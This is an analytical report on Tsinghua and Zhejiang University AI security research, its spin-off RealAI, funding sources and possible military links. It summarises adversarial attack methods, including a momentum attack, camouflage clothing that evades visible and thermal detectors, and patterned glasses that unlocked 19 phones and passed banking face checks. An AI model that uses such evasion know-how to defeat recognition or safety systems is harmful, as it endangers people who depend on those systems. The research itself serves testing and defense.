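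The team tested this on 1,000 pictures, with a maximum change of 16 brightness levels. For the two methods that take several steps, they used ten steps and set μ to 1. They computed the changes on the Inception v3 network, then tested the altered pictures on other networks.

| Attack computed on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 | Success on a specially defended network |
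|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Ten small steps | 100% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 7.8% |

Momentum more than doubled the success of the ten-step attack on Inception v4, but the attack still did poorly against the defended network. The team did better by attacking several networks at once, averaging their raw outputs and computing the gradient from the average. Pictures built on three ordinary networks fooled a fourth 87.9 percent of the time. Pictures built on six networks fooled a defended seventh between 23 and 40 percent of the time, depending on the network.

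### Training on the worst case

The most popular defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while they train it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

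The part inside the brackets is the attack, which searches for the change δ, no larger than ε at any pixel, that maximizes the loss. The outer part is the training, which searches for the weights θ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over all the examples (𝔼).

For the simple cat classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer: the worst change lowers the score by 2. Training must therefore raise the scores of cat pictures above 2, or shrink the weights so that an attacker can do less. For neural networks, developers have to approximate the worst change by taking repeated gradient steps for every batch of pictures. This slows training, and the defense is weak if the approximation is poor.

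*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) lists several weaknesses of adversarial training. A network may resist only the attack used in its training, or only the kind of change allowed there. For example, it may resist small changes to every pixel but not large changes to the background. Training can also make the network's gradients useless to an attacker without changing which pictures it gets wrong, so adversarial examples built on another network can still fool it.

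The formula includes an attack, so it is normal for researchers in this field to publish attack papers, and these papers are not evidence of a military sponsor.

### The 2017 competition

Researchers usually tested their own defenses, so it was hard to tell a strong defense from one that nobody had attacked properly. In 2017, Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organized a competition between independent teams. It was part of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS.

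The competition had three tracks. In one, teams wrote programs to make a classifier give any wrong answer, and in another, to make it give a particular wrong answer. In the third, teams submitted classifiers meant to withstand both kinds of attack. The attackers could neither see the defenses nor test pictures on them. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 pictures they had kept secret, with a maximum change of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels, and then ran every defense on the results. Each program had 500 seconds to process 100 pictures. An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defense on one picture, and a defense earned a point for each correct answer. The organizers converted the points to a scale from 0 to 1.

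One Tsinghua team, TSAIL, won all three tracks.

| Track | Entries | TSAIL's score | Second place | Organizers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause any wrong answer | 91 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 |
| Cause a chosen wrong answer | 65 | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 |
| Defense | 107 | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.773 |

TSAIL used the momentum method in both attack tracks. For the defense, it trained a second network to estimate the noise an attacker had added and subtract it before classification. A simple noise filter of this kind aims to match the original picture pixel by pixel. But as the cat example shows, tiny leftover errors can still add up if they line up with the weights. TSAIL therefore trained the filter to match the classifier's internal response to the original picture:

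$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here *x̂* is the cleaned picture, *x* is the original and *f*ₗ is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the team used 14 kinds of attack to prepare the filters, trained one filter for each of four classifiers and averaged the four outputs.

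The winning score was an average over all attacks, but a real attacker would choose the most effective one. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) noted that the winning defense was right only 11.8 percent of the time against some attacks. The entry that finished 24th, by Rafael Moraes, never fell below 53.6 percent. By worst-case accuracy, which matters more for security, TSAIL would have lost the defense track. Its winning attack also fooled one defense only 13.6 percent of the time, while the runner-up fooled every defense at least 34.1 percent of the time.

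The 2017 competition is now dated, because it tested image classifiers that predate today's large models, using changes too small to see. The results show that the Tsinghua team was among the best in the world at this problem at the time. The competition also shows how open the field was, since Kurakin and colleagues wrote their account of it with coauthors from the Tsinghua team, Johns Hopkins, Yale, Microsoft and Sony.

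You Zheng's article credits the three wins to Zhang Bo's team, but Kurakin and colleagues list the team members as Dong Yinpeng, Liao Fangzhou, Liang Ming, Pang Tianyu, Zhu Jun and Hu Xiaolin, not Zhang Bo. You Zheng was probably using "team" to mean a wider group of researchers around a senior figure. Final entries were due on October 1, 2017, so the defense project could have funded them only if it had begun by then.

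### A defense that takes a second look

Later work moved from altered image files to objects in the physical world. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern stuck on an object, such as glasses or a car, to make a camera system misread it. Most defenses try to find or erase the patch in a single image. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu et al., 2025) instead has the system move its camera to get another view. All six authors were at Tsinghua, including the corresponding authors, Su Hang and Zhu Jun.

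Their system, REIN-EAD, has two parts. A perception model combines the latest image with a running summary of the earlier ones and gives an answer. A policy model then uses the new summary to decide where to point the camera:

$$\{\hat{y}_t, b_t\} = f(o_t, b_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(b_t)$$

At step *t*, *o* is the image, *b* the summary, *ŷ* the answer and *a* the camera movement. The team trained the policy by trial and error, rewarding movements that made the answers more accurate and less uncertain. Their earlier version planned only the next movement and tended to return to views it had already used. REIN-EAD chooses movements for their benefit over a whole series of views, up to 16 in the face recognition tests. Training it doesn't require a simulator through which gradients can be computed.

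In the team's face recognition tests, the momentum attack of 2017 let an impostor pass as someone else every time when there was no defense, and 2.1 percent of the time with REIN-EAD. Attackers who knew about the defense and designed patches against it succeeded in at most 7.4 percent of attempts to impersonate someone and 14.4 percent of attempts to avoid recognition. Accuracy on unaltered faces stayed at about 89 percent.

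More views alone are not enough to stop an attack. When the team moved the camera at random and combined the images, a patch designed to work from several angles still succeeded 77 percent of the time. The team also limited how far the camera could turn, so that the system couldn't avoid the attack simply by turning the camera away from the patch.

In the CARLA driving simulator, patches on vehicles cut an undefended detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds and outlines objects, from 81 to between 28 and 39. With REIN-EAD, average precision stayed at about 82. The results were weaker when the system had to identify everyday objects. Attacks designed against the defense succeeded 29 percent of the time in that task, compared with 45 percent for the best rival defense.

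All of these tests took place in simulation. Yang and colleagues describe the method as suitable for complex real-world tasks, but a real camera takes time to move, and other objects in the scene move too. No one has yet shown that a robot or a car could use the method at speed.

### Clothing that hides people from two kinds of camera

Some detection systems combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, which records heat. These should be harder to fool, because a printed pattern has little effect on a thermal image and a material that blocks heat may look normal to an ordinary camera. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a shirt and trousers that fool both cameras, which they describe in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*.

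Four of the five authors were at Tsinghua, and the fifth, Hu Zhanhao, was at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhu Jun and Hu Xiaolin, both members of the 2017 team, were the corresponding authors. Hu Xiaolin had worked on the problem for years, and in 2021 he and Zhu Xiaopei, one of the two lead authors of the new paper, published a way to fool thermal cameras with a board of small light bulbs.

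The clothing consists of 25-millimeter squares. Each square is either printed fabric, which can have any color but lets body heat through, or thin aluminum film, which looks cooler to a thermal camera but has a fixed color. The formula for square *i* is

$$X_i = p_i \,[\,\text{chosen color},\ \text{body heat}\,] + (1 - p_i)\,[\,\text{film color},\ \text{film heat}\,]$$

where *p* is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. An earlier design from another group had laid a special film over the print, which dimmed the pattern underneath.

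Choosing the pattern is hard because color can vary smoothly, but each square must be either fabric or film. At each step, the team improved the colors of a random 70 percent of the squares without changing their material. For the rest, they kept the colors and adjusted the choice of material. They did this on a three-dimensional computer model of a clothed person so that the pattern would work from every side, and a tailor then made the clothes.

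In the computer tests, detectors missed the wearer 99.6 percent of the time on average. For the physical tests, five volunteers walked around indoors and outdoors, between 2 and 15 meters from the cameras, and the team collected 5,220 pairs of images. The detectors missed people in the adversarial clothing 71.0 percent of the time. They also missed people in ordinary clothes about 14 percent of the time, so the clothing itself accounts for somewhat less than the full 71.0 percent. When the volunteers held up an earlier patch, the detectors missed them about 28 percent of the time.

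The team computed each of these patterns with full knowledge of the detector it was meant to fool. In another computer test, they computed one pattern using several detectors and tried it on four others, where it succeeded between 76 and 99 percent of the time. The attack still worked at least 70 percent of the time against each of the eight defenses they tried. The code is public.

### From image classifiers to large models

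Some of the same researchers now work on the safety of large AI models, such as chatbots. Dong Yinpeng completed his doctorate under Zhu Jun in 2022 and became an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI in February 2025. His staff page, Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*, lists large-model safety and alignment among his research interests. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend.

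The group has moved from AI security into AI safety. Its STAIR method trains a model to reason about a request's risks before answering. In early 2025 the team reported that it had raised a small open model's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, to 0.94 out of 1. Zhu Jun, Su Hang and Dong have also worked with students on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. MultiTrust has 32 tasks for models that handle both text and images, and the team has used it to test more than 20 such models. T2VSafetyBench covers models that make videos from text, and the older ARES covers the robustness of image classifiers.

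Tsinghua University says on its page that Google, OpenAI and IBM include the momentum method in their test platforms, that OpenAI used this line of work to evaluate its o1 model, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model benefited from the group's safety training method. Universities write such pages to advertise their staff, so the companies' own documents would be better evidence. The claim about test platforms is easy to believe, because the momentum method remains a standard reference point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents an improvement to eight momentum-based attacks, including the 2017 original.

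### Who gains from the work

All of this research could in principle serve both civilian and military users, so calling it dual-use doesn't help anyone decide whether to work with the group. It is more useful to ask what a military user would need in order to benefit from each result.

The 2017 momentum attack alters an image file. This can help someone get a picture past a website's spam filter, but an army can rarely edit the images in an enemy's camera. The attack has mainly benefited researchers and companies that want to test their own systems. Its military value is indirect, because the same mathematics helps people design patterns for real objects.

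The clothing has the clearest military use, because soldiers have a reason to hide from drones. Burglars and protesters who fear surveillance also have a reason to hide from cameras. Zhu and colleagues cite self-driving cars and medical AI as reasons to study combined detectors. Makers of self-driving cars need to know when their systems miss a pedestrian, but pedestrians have no reason to hide from cars.

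A soldier could not use the published design as it is, though. The physical tests stopped at 15 meters, and at the distance of most military drones the small squares would blur together. A shirt with patches of foil would also stand out to a human observer. An army would have to redesign the pattern for longer distances and for the detectors it expected to face, but the published method would give it a good start. Detector makers also benefit from knowing about the weakness, although none of the eight defenses in the paper would fix it.

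Defenses can also have military uses. REIN-EAD would help a delivery robot that someone tries to confuse with a sticker, but it would also help an armed drone recognize a camouflaged vehicle by circling it, which would endanger the people inside. The method suits machines that can move and have time to look again, including many military drones. The defense may therefore be more useful to an army than the 2017 attack.

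The benchmarks for large models seem the least useful in combat. They measure whether a model gives harmful or unreliable answers, which matters to any buyer, including an army choosing a chatbot for office work. A malicious user could use the scores to find the model that is easiest to misuse. Tests that reveal weaknesses also benefit companies that sell AI security services, such as RealAI, which grew out of this research.

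Once a method and its code are public, the US Army and a laboratory in Berkeley have the same access to them as the PLA, and the makers of vulnerable systems can start working on a fix. Such ideas also come from outside Tsinghua. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2020 American "invisibility cloak" against ordinary cameras and several earlier attempts by other groups to fool both kinds of camera at once.

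But publication does less to reduce the advantage of knowing the researchers. Someone who has already made adversarial clothing can probably make the next version faster than someone who has only read the paper. An army would prefer an unpublished version, because opponents can train their detectors on public patterns. An open paper is therefore much stronger evidence about what it offers the public than about what its authors may do for a private customer, and it doesn't suggest that these authors have one.

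### What the funding acknowledgements show

Two of the three main papers described here list their funders, and neither list includes the Central Military Commission, the PLA or a defense company.

| Paper | State funders named | Companies named | Defense funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack (2017) | National Natural Science Foundation of China, five grants; Beijing Natural Science Foundation, one grant | NVIDIA, Microsoft Research Asia, Intel (through a joint institute with Tsinghua) | None |
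| REIN-EAD (2025) | No acknowledgements after the conclusion | None as funders; the authors list a joint center with Bosch among their affiliations | None |
| Adversarial clothing (2026) | National Natural Science Foundation of China, two grants | None | None |

Dong and colleagues also thank a Tsinghua institute for intelligent computing. Their list is the most informative of the three, because it names three American companies as supporters of the attack that won the 2017 competition. The paper does not credit the Central Military Commission with funding the attack. This doesn't rule out military money, but the documented support is civilian and corporate.

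The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of basic research. Some of its money comes from partners, although its name looks purely civilian. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Joint Funds* (2026), a notice for researchers, explains that the foundation sets up joint funds with provincial governments, companies and other bodies. Recent partners include a battery maker, a food company and a shipping line. Grant numbers from joint funds start with U. For example, Yanshan University (2024) announced grant U24A6008, for vehicle suspensions, from a joint fund for regional development.

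Some of the partners are defense organizations. *Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a fund that supports the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. According to CSET, researchers from hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries have coauthored papers subsidized by the fund. Many of them may have seen only a grant number that didn't reveal the fund's defense ties.

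CETC, the military electronics company that once had a joint center with Tsinghua, has a similar arrangement through its joint fund with NSFC. Shi Xiaojun and Jin Bo (2021), two CETC researchers, reported in *国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金(中国电科)项目资助成效研究* that the fund had supported 64 projects since 2019. They named military AI among the fields in which these projects had given the company an early lead.

NSFC also has a fund named after the physicist Ye Qisun. According to NSFC's guide for this year, *关于发布 2026 年度国家自然科学基金“叶企孙”科学基金项目指南的通告* (2026), the fund is for basic research that meets the needs of industry. Some of the topics are civilian, such as disposing of nuclear waste and drilling on Mars. Others are plainly military, such as assessing the damage from a penetrating warhead, jamming radio links between buoys and aircraft, and hiding a ship's funnel from both radar and infrared sensors. Another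 topic is how one person can control several small unmanned vehicles through a brain-computer interface. Each project gets about 2.6 million yuan over four years.

Two grant numbers in the table start with U: U1611461 for the momentum attack and U2341228 for the clothing. Neither paper names the joint fund or its partner. The partner could be a province, a civilian company or a defense organization, so the U alone is not evidence of military money. Anyone considering a collaboration should look up the grant's full title and the fund it came from, or ask the authors.

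Even a complete acknowledgement doesn't give the amount of a grant or show whether it paid for the experiments or a student's living costs. Authors may thank every funder they have, including some with no interest in the paper, or leave one out. If the commission's project produced classified work on fooling AI systems, that work and its funding would not appear in a public paper.

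## RealAI, a company founded from Tsinghua's AI security research

RealAI (瑞莱智慧), a Beijing company, sells tools that test and protect AI systems and detect AI-generated fakes. It grew out of Tsinghua's research on attacking and defending neural networks. The company counts Chinese ministries, banks and state-owned enterprises among its customers, but no known public record shows a sale to the PLA. Its closest documented link to military money is Zhang Bo, who was RealAI's chief scientist and whose team at Tsinghua took on the 100-million-yuan defense project.

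### Founding and ties to Tsinghua

According to a RealAI recruiting notice (2025), the company started in July 2018 with the support of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The notice's verb for this support, 依托 (*yituo*, "to rely on"), could describe a professor's informal backing or a formal stake, so it doesn't show what the institute contributed.

The institute was itself new. Boynton (2018), in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, reported on July 13 that Zhang Bo would be its dean. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Google executive Jeff Dean were to support it through committee roles. You Zheng's article about the military AI laboratory had appeared a month earlier, but nothing published connects the defense project to the founding of the institute or the company.

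English-language reports can confuse the institute with another one. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) credits Tsinghua's "Institute for AI Industry Research", a separate body that did not exist in 2018, although the Chinese name that follows in the same sentence is correct.

Zhang was still dean of the institute in July 2021, when *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出* (Ma Aiping, 2021) also named him as RealAI's chief scientist. He was in his eighties, and a chief scientist may run a company's research or only lend it his name. Tian Tian, who had done his doctorate under Zhu Jun, was the chief executive. Zhu Jun has also appeared in public as RealAI's chief scientist, although the recruiting notice and the funding reports don't mention him.

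No known public document shows whether Tsinghua owns shares in RealAI or licenses patents to it. A prospective partner could look up the company's direct shareholders in China's company register. Licenses are harder to trace, because the parties don't always register them.

Tsinghua has used both arrangements with another company, Infinigence (无问芯穹), which helps customers run large AI models on different kinds of chips. According to Tsinghua University (清华大学, 2026), a team led by Wang Yu in the electronic engineering department did the research and filed more than 40 patent applications. A group that included Tsinghua alumni registered the company in May 2023, and the university licensed some of the patents to it that December. In March 2025 the university contributed the technology to the company in exchange for shares. By then Infinigence had raised nearly 1 billion yuan.

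So for almost two years, Infinigence had a close tie to Tsinghua that its shareholder list would not have shown. RealAI is five years older and may have developed differently.

### What the company sells

RealAI's product range is broader than its origins in AI security research suggest. Two company directories, Craft's *RealAI* and G2, list several products that are missing from the company's recent recruiting notice. Such directories often carry old or unchecked descriptions, and Craft is the only source found for one of these products, an AI firewall.

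| Product | What it is for | Connection to the Tsinghua research |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe and security testing | Finding and reducing weaknesses in a customer's AI model | Direct: testers need good attacks |
| AI firewall | Screening inputs before they reach the model | Close: the inputs to stop include adversarial examples |
| DeepReal and RealBelieve | Detecting AI-generated pictures, video, sound or text | Partial: forgers also try to fool the detector |
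| "Large Model Security Base" | Protecting large models in use | Close to the group's newer work |
| RealSecure | Computing on private data without exposing it | Weak |
| Financial risk control, management of industrial equipment | Ordinary business uses of AI | None evident |

Security testing is the most direct use of the published papers. To test a face recognition system, an engineer runs known attacks on it, records how often each one succeeds, and repeats the tests after every attempted fix. A team that invents attacks can also use ones that the system's developers have never seen.

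A firewall protects a model without retraining it, which is useful to a bank that bought its face recognition from another company and can't change the weights. The filter that won the defense track of Google's 2017 competition also processed images before they reached the classifier. RealAI may use something similar, but no public technical description of its firewall has been found.

### The glasses that unlocked 19 phones

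RealAI's best-known publicity came from an attack on phone face unlocking. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, January 2021) reported that the company had tested 20 phones with a pair of patterned glasses. The wearer unlocked all 19 Android phones, which ranged from cheap models to flagships and covered the five leading Chinese brands. One flagship had been on sale for only about a month. The remaining phone, an iPhone 11, stayed locked.

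The glasses also got past the face checks in some government and financial apps. In one case the testers opened a bank account online in another person's name. Fooling the apps was arguably more serious than unlocking the phones, because anyone can download a banking app without first getting hold of the victim's phone.

The iPhone may have resisted the attack because it measures the shape of a face as well as photographing it, but the test included only one iPhone, so this is a guess. RealAI chose the phones, ran the test itself and had a commercial interest in a dramatic result. Still, a success rate of 19 out of 19 is unlikely to be luck. It shows that the weakness Tsinghua researchers had studied in image files also existed in consumer phones. Phone makers have had almost six years to respond, so the result is weak evidence about phones on sale now.

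RealAI recommended that face recognition apps add a module to check for adversarial examples. An AI firewall does much the same thing, so the demonstration also served as an advertisement.

### Detecting fakes

RealAI presented DeepReal at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2021. DeepReal detects deepfakes, which are pictures, videos or recordings in which AI has imitated a real person. According to Ma's report, it was more than 99 percent accurate on academic test sets and on fakes made with popular tools such as the face-swapping app ZAO. It needed 30 milliseconds per frame, or about 33 frames a second, which is fast enough to keep up with ordinary video.

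An accuracy of 99 percent is less impressive when fakes are rare. Suppose a website checks a million pictures a day, 1,000 of them fake, and the detector is wrong about 1 percent of fakes and 1 percent of genuine pictures. It catches 990 fakes, but it also flags 9,990 genuine pictures:

$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

Only about one in eleven flagged videos is then actually fake, and people have to check the rest. The detector is more useful where fakes are common or where an investigator already suspects a particular video.

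Tang Jiayu, then a vice president of RealAI, said detection is also difficult because forgers keep inventing new methods and the detection algorithms have structural flaws of their own. A detector is a classifier, so a forger can try to alter a fake slightly until the detector accepts it as real. The Tsinghua research helps most in defending against such alterations, which is a separate skill from recognizing the traces that a face-swapping program leaves behind.

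In June 2024 RealAI launched RealBelieve for individual users. TMTPOST's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* describes a browser plugin that warns people about AI-generated content as they browse and checks faces in live video. Earlier products required users to upload a file. Live checking would have suited a fraud that TMTPOST recounts, in which a Hong Kong company lost HK$200 million after an employee had a video call with a fake chief financial officer. TMTPOST gives no test results for RealBelieve, which was still in beta.

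### Safety for large models

RealAI followed the Tsinghua group in moving from image classifiers to large models. *RealSafe-R1* (April 2025) presented safer versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers gave the original R1 explicit instructions to behave safely and collected the reasoning it produced. They then trained smaller versions of R1 on these examples so that the models would reason about safety without the instructions. In their tests, the new models were safer than the originals and reasoned about equally well.

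RealAI has a clear tie to this work because it published a RealSafe-R1 model under its own account on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The project may explain the claim on Dong Yinpeng's Tsinghua page that DeepSeek's R1 benefited from the group's safety training. R1 is an open model that anyone can retrain, so a safer version does not show that DeepSeek itself used the method.

English descriptions of RealAI reproduce the ambiguity of *anquan*. Notrice calls it a provider of "AI security infrastructure", while TMTPOST calls it an "AI safety company". Both descriptions fit its products. Tian Tian has also talked about much larger dangers, telling TMTPOST that if people don't address AI safety now, they may not get another chance, and that superintelligence would need a comprehensive safety system.

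### Who invested

In April 2024 RealAI announced what it called a strategic financing round. In the announcement, the company gave no amount and named one investor, the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the city government backs.

ChinaVenture (投中网, 2026), in *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*, reported on July 21 that RealAI had completed two more rounds, Series B1 and B2, worth several hundred million yuan in total. The company planned to spend the money mainly on large-model systems that customers could trust with critical business. A report the same day by Ke Yang (2026), in *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*, has almost the same wording, so both are probably based on a company announcement and are not independent confirmation. Neither breaks the total down by investor or gives a valuation. Craft lists a valuation of 2 billion yuan from July 2021, which is too old to be of much use.

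| Investor | Round | Known link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 2024 | City government fund |
| Digital trade fund of China Merchants Group | 2026 | The central government owns the group |
| Shuimu Tsinghua Alumni Seed Fund | 2026 | None given; the name refers to alumni, not the university |
| Xinglian Capital, Zhuoyuan Asia, Zhuoyuan Capital, Fudi Venture Capital | 2026 | None given |

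The other money may also include state capital, despite the blank entries. Chinese venture funds often raise money from local governments and state companies, and the announcements don't list the funds' own backers.

State money is common in Chinese technology companies. Cities invest to attract employers and tax revenue, and China Merchants is a conglomerate with large businesses in ports, shipping and finance. Neither investor is a military body. Their stakes show that state institutions wanted RealAI to grow, but not that it does defense work. The stakes may also give the investors some influence over the company, though outsiders can't tell how much without knowing how large the stakes are.

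A state investor can help a young company find state customers. Notrice reports that a RealAI language model for government policy was already in use in Beijing when the city's fund invested, but it does not identify the office that used it. The city may have been both a part owner and a customer.

### Who buys from it

RealAI describes its customers by sector and hardly ever by name.

| Source | Sectors named | Number of customers |
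|---|---|---|
| Notrice, April 2024 | Infrastructure, government, finance | More than 300, including ministries and banks |
| TMTPOST, June 2024 | Government, finance, others | More than 100 |
| RealAI, May 2025 | Government, finance, education, security | Hundreds, including ministries and state-owned enterprises |

The first two figures are only two months apart. Both could be true, since a company with 300 customers also has more than 100, but the difference suggests that little can be concluded from the totals.

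The security sector in the 2025 notice is 安防 (*anfang*), which covers cameras, alarms and access control. Its customers range from office landlords to police forces. Craft lists "public safety" among RealAI's markets. The notice also lists openings for engineers with experience in surveillance or in attacking and defending face recognition. One post requires on-site work in Guangxi, a region in southern China, for a customer the notice doesn't name. Police forces would be natural buyers of these products, but no public record found so far names one as a RealAI customer.

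No known award notice, company page or press report documents a PLA contract with RealAI. There is also no known public record of the company being on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports of controlled goods and technology need a license.

Some of RealAI's descriptions are broad enough to include a defense customer. The state-owned enterprises in the notice could include one of the 12 defense conglomerates, but they could equally be power companies and telephone operators. Tian Tian told Ma in 2021 that deepfakes might become a weapon in disinformation campaigns between countries, and might even wreck military or intelligence operations on future battlefields. He also said that they put police and court evidence at risk. As a chief executive launching a detector, he had every reason to list such dangers, and none of these statements identifies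 a buyer.

The PLA is a plausible customer, because it has sought deepfake tools from other suppliers. Any purchase from RealAI might not be public, because it was classified or because a larger contractor built RealAI's software into its own system and was the only company named on the award notice. Secrecy credentials don't appear in RealAI's recruiting notice. A careful researcher would check whether the company holds them and search award notices for its full Chinese name, 北京瑞莱智慧科技有限公司, and for any subsidiaries, because searching for "RealAI" would miss most Chinese records.

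Spin-offs also make it harder to follow research from a university to a state buyer. A professor can publish a method, a former student can build a product from it, and a ministry can buy the product without the university signing the contract, knowing about it, or being named in the records. The company can also add things that were not in the paper, such as unpublished attacks, software that works on the customer's cameras, and engineers to install it. Someone who reads only Tsinghua's papers and contracts would miss both the sale and these additions. But a sale by the company would not be evidence that the professor took part in it.

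### Zhipu and the Entity List

The United States has acted against Zhipu, another company with roots at Tsinghua. Researchers from the university's computer science department founded it in 2019. They came from a group that worked on organizing knowledge and mining data. Zhipu develops large language models that compete with those of OpenAI and DeepSeek. It grew out of the same department as RealAI but has different founders and products.

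In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying they had advanced China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The published rule did not identify a contract, a military user or a particular model. Zhipu strongly objected, saying that the decision had no basis in fact and that the listing would not substantially affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology of large models.

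Outsiders can't tell which side is right from what either has published. American officials may hold intelligence they don't want to reveal, and a company in Zhipu's position would deny the charge whether or not it was true. The listing is solid evidence of what the US government concluded, but much weaker evidence of what Zhipu did.

The listing immediately required suppliers anywhere in the world to get a license before sending Zhipu goods, software or technology that fall under American export rules. The department normally refuses such licenses. The United States had already restricted the most advanced AI chips for all Chinese buyers, but the listing covers much more and can include an ordinary server with American parts. It does not ban foreigners from using Zhipu's models or, by itself, from investing in the company.

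The commercial damage is harder to see. In March 2025, two months after the listing, investors backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into Zhipu. The company kept releasing open models that anyone abroad could download, and in January 2026 it went public in Hong Kong. That month it also released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips. These events fit Zhipu's prediction that it would cope, but they don't show how much faster it would have grown with unrestricted access to American hardware.

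The listing affects Tsinghua's scientists less directly. It names Zhipu and its subsidiaries, so it does not restrict exports to the university. But a professor may work for both Tsinghua and Zhipu. A foreign colleague who sends controlled software to such a professor needs a license if they know it will end up at Zhipu, even if they address it to the campus. Zhipu's listing does not require RealAI's partners to get a license, because the two companies are separate.

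## Defense links and AI security research at Zhejiang University

Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, like Tsinghua, has documented defense ties and internationally known AI security researchers. These researchers have given phones commands using sounds that people can't hear and gotten abusive comments past commercial filters. But no university official is known to have written anything like You Zheng's article, which named a military project and a group of AI researchers in the same passage. The evidence of defense work concerns the university as a whole and a few laboratories. Public information about the AI security groups comes mostly from their papers, prizes and civilian grants.

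### The university's defense ties

The Education Ministry oversees Zhejiang University. According to Joske's tracker data, the university's joint-construction agreement with SASTIND dates to 2016. Joske cites a Chinese article from August of that year reporting that SASTIND ran 16 universities jointly with the Education Ministry and 25 with local governments. Zhejiang University therefore probably joined as part of a national campaign, so the agreement is weak evidence of its particular strengths.

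The university also holds secret-level credentials, the middle tier, so it can take part in classified military projects. The tracker credits it with at least three defense laboratories:

| Laboratory | Field | How firm the identification is |
|---|---|---|
| Education Ministry Key Laboratory of High-Performance Embedded Computing | Computers built into other machines, such as aircraft or cars | Strong: labeled Type B, and one version of its Chinese name includes "national defense" |
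| Education Ministry Key Laboratory of Aerospace Numerical Simulation and Verification | Computer simulation for aerospace | Fair: ASPI lists it as a defense laboratory but gives no Type B label |
| Unnamed Education Ministry laboratory | Probably control science | Weak: ASPI knows neither its name nor, for certain, its college |

The same entry mentions a claim that the university had ten "key national laboratories" in 2015. The Chinese term given, 国家重点实验室, is the ordinary term for state key laboratories. Some of the ten may do defense work, but adding them to the three would be a mistake.

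The university's income from defense research is not public. Its total research funding in 2018 was 4.56 billion yuan. Defense research would account for about 46 million yuan of that at a 1 percent share, and almost 1.4 billion at 30 percent, which was the share at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in 2015.

Zhejiang University treats defense research money as a separate category. Its 2019 rules on research funds, *浙江大学科研经费管理办法*, cover government grants, money for running research bases and income from outside contracts, but expressly exclude "defense-type research funds" (国防类科研经费). The university's 2021 rules on leftover project money list an Institute of Advanced Technology alongside the offices for science and for social science. Chinese universities often give their defense research offices such bland names, so the institute may manage the excluded funds, but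 the rules do not describe its projects.

According to Joske's data, the university receives money for cyber security research from the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. This is the most sensitive item in the tracker, because many foreign partners would worry about ties to an intelligence agency at least as much as ties to the PLA. Joske also wrote that the ministry recruits hackers from Zhejiang University, among other leading universities. However, he does not name any project, sum or researcher at Zhejiang University, and the recruitment claim is about where some hackers studied, so it is not evidence about their professors.

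ASPI's current risk rating for Zhejiang University is behind a paywall. ASPI's public table rates Peking University and one other civilian university, both with secret-level credentials, as high risk. Zhejiang University also has secret-level credentials, but its rating could differ. ASPI still updates the university's subscription page, but an update need not involve a new military link. In October 2026, for example, ASPI added a semiconductor expert.

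The SASTIND agreement and defense funding are well supported. The credentials, the laboratories and the intelligence funding rest mainly on ASPI's 2019 research, and parts of its entry on the university were already out of date. For example, it lists a joint laboratory with the American chipmaker National Semiconductor, which Texas Instruments had bought in 2011.

### Institutions with similar names

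Zhejiang Lab, a research institution in Hangzhou, is separate from Zhejiang University, which founded it in 2017 with the provincial government and the technology company Alibaba. People confuse the two mostly in English, because the laboratory's Chinese name, 之江实验室, uses an old name for the local river, while the university's uses the name of the province. In May 2025 Zhejiang Lab and a satellite company launched the first 12 satellites of a planned network that will run AI models in orbit. A satellite that analyzes its own pictures could help a flood agency or an army. The project belongs to Zhejiang Lab, and the university's SASTIND agreement and secrecy credentials do not extend to the laboratory. Researchers who hold posts at both institutions need checking under both names.

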